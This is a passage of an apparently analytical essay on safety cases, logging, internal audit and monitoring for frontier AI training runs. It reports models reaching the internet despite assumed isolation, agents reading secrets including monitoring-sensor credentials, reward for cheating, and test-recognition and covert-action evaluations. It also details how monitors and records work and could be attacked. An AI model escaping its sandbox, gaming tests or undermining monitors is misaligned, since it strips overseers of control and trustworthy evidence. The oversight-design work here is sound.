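| Training does not reward cheating | Versions of every task and grader, a sample of highly rewarded transcripts, the rate of cheating at each checkpoint |
| The model does not behave well only because it recognises a test | Rates of test recognition at each checkpoint, compared with a limit set in advance |
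| The chain of thought remains useful evidence | Records showing that automated graders never received it |
| The model cannot reach outside systems | Network logs, and attempts to escape by recent checkpoints of the same model |
| Monitors would notice an escape | Coverage figures, detection rates for planted events, false-alarm rates |
| Staff could stop the run in time | Times from unannounced drills |

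Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, a point OpenAI's August report had left open. A developer could check compliance by logging exactly what each grader received. Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, which is a good reason to check the logs instead of relying on the intended settings.

The team responsible for a run has an interest in concluding that it is safe. OpenAI therefore proposes that someone outside the group that wrote the safety case prepare a "dissent report" on its weaknesses, and that the training team respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Senior leaders' performance reviews would take into account the safety case and the response to any incident. These checks are useful, but everyone with a veto works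 for the company whose next model depends on the run.

A safety case can become out of date during the run it covers. In September, the safety case for OpenAI's training run assumed that the model could not reach the internet, but the model reached it. The guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run when such a discovery undermines the argument. To carry out that plan, a developer must know which runs depend on the same assumption. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents, so it should be able to identify those runs if each case lists its assumptions.

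On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether strong tests can elicit this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

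The claim about internal use depends especially heavily on complete logs, because finding no recorded attempts means little if some sessions weren't logged. Good logs would also let Apollo publish more, because its agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

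### Internal audit and access for authorities

Someone also has to check that the records are complete after the outside assessors leave. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving this job to internal auditors who report directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have such auditors. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover the organisation's own controls.

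Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model's behaviour, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Logging, access controls and monitoring belong to the systems around the model. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of these as moderate in cost and disruption, because ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed and logging systems change more slowly than models. Auditing a model's behaviour is more expensive, and the results go out of date faster.

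They favour a chief auditor employed by the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. A yearly audit alone would be too slow, since they estimate that a major model is released roughly every 110 days. Some checks, such as comparing the register with chip activity, could run continuously, while people examined a smaller number of runs in depth.

Government authorities could benefit from these records without having the same access as an auditor. A developer could give them daily totals for training, inference and unexplained use, and let inspectors examine selected entries in a secure room at the company. The inference totals would be new information for authorities that rely on the main compute thresholds for AI models. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that these thresholds apply only to training, so they don't cover the compute used to run agents.

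Ansari also rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production. The rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it can withstand a dishonest operator. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state-backed operator. An authority that suspected a developer of falsifying its ledger would need outside evidence, such as a cloud provider's bills or readings from an electricity meter the developer does not control.

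### Objections to keeping so much

Recording everything could expose a great deal about employees. OpenAI says its staff can let models used for internal work reach Slack, code and company systems, so a transcript may contain private messages or a frank opinion of a manager. Ansari similarly argues that monitoring customers' individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs.

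This objection is serious for internal assistants but weak for training and evaluations, where agents usually work on prepared tasks with no employee in the conversation. The Hugging Face breach and most of Anthropic's known incidents came from evaluations, so developers can keep complete records of the settings where some of the worst failures have occurred, and do so without reading much private correspondence. For internal assistants, automated monitors could examine every session while people read only flagged passages. Developers should also log each time someone opens a transcript and forbid managers from using the records to rank staff. OpenAI's guidelines would let employees request original transcripts during an investigation, so private details should be removed first.

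Research would also slow down. Help Net Security reports that the stricter requirements for OpenAI's research environments caused significant costs and delays, and that many jobs for its Astra models had to wait until staff moved them to safer systems. OpenAI also says its safety requirements slow its releases. But poor controls also cause delays. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer and halted work on its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn. It might not have needed such broad pauses if it could have identified and stopped only the affected jobs.

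Monitoring still uses chips that could otherwise go to research. Sisodia points out that there is no established method for dividing a monitoring budget between, say, reading chains of thought and tracing hardware. Developers could reasonably record everything, because storage is cheap, and concentrate expensive review on agents with powerful tools or access to sensitive systems. They could also review random samples from the rest to check whether those priorities were wrong.

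The most troubling objection to central records is that they make an attractive target, because they may contain passwords, unpublished research and details of how the monitors work. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July, for example, included credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors access to technical information also raises security risks. They suggest limiting access by role, time and quantity, and letting auditors view the most sensitive records only in a controlled environment.

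A developer can also separate permissions. The machines that run agents need permission to send records but never to read them, and a monitor that reads transcripts does not need permission to change its own settings. Software can remove passwords from transcripts before storing them. Keeping a second copy of the records under different administrators would make it harder for someone using one stolen account to erase the evidence. The system should raise an alert if a machine stops sending records while it is still running jobs.
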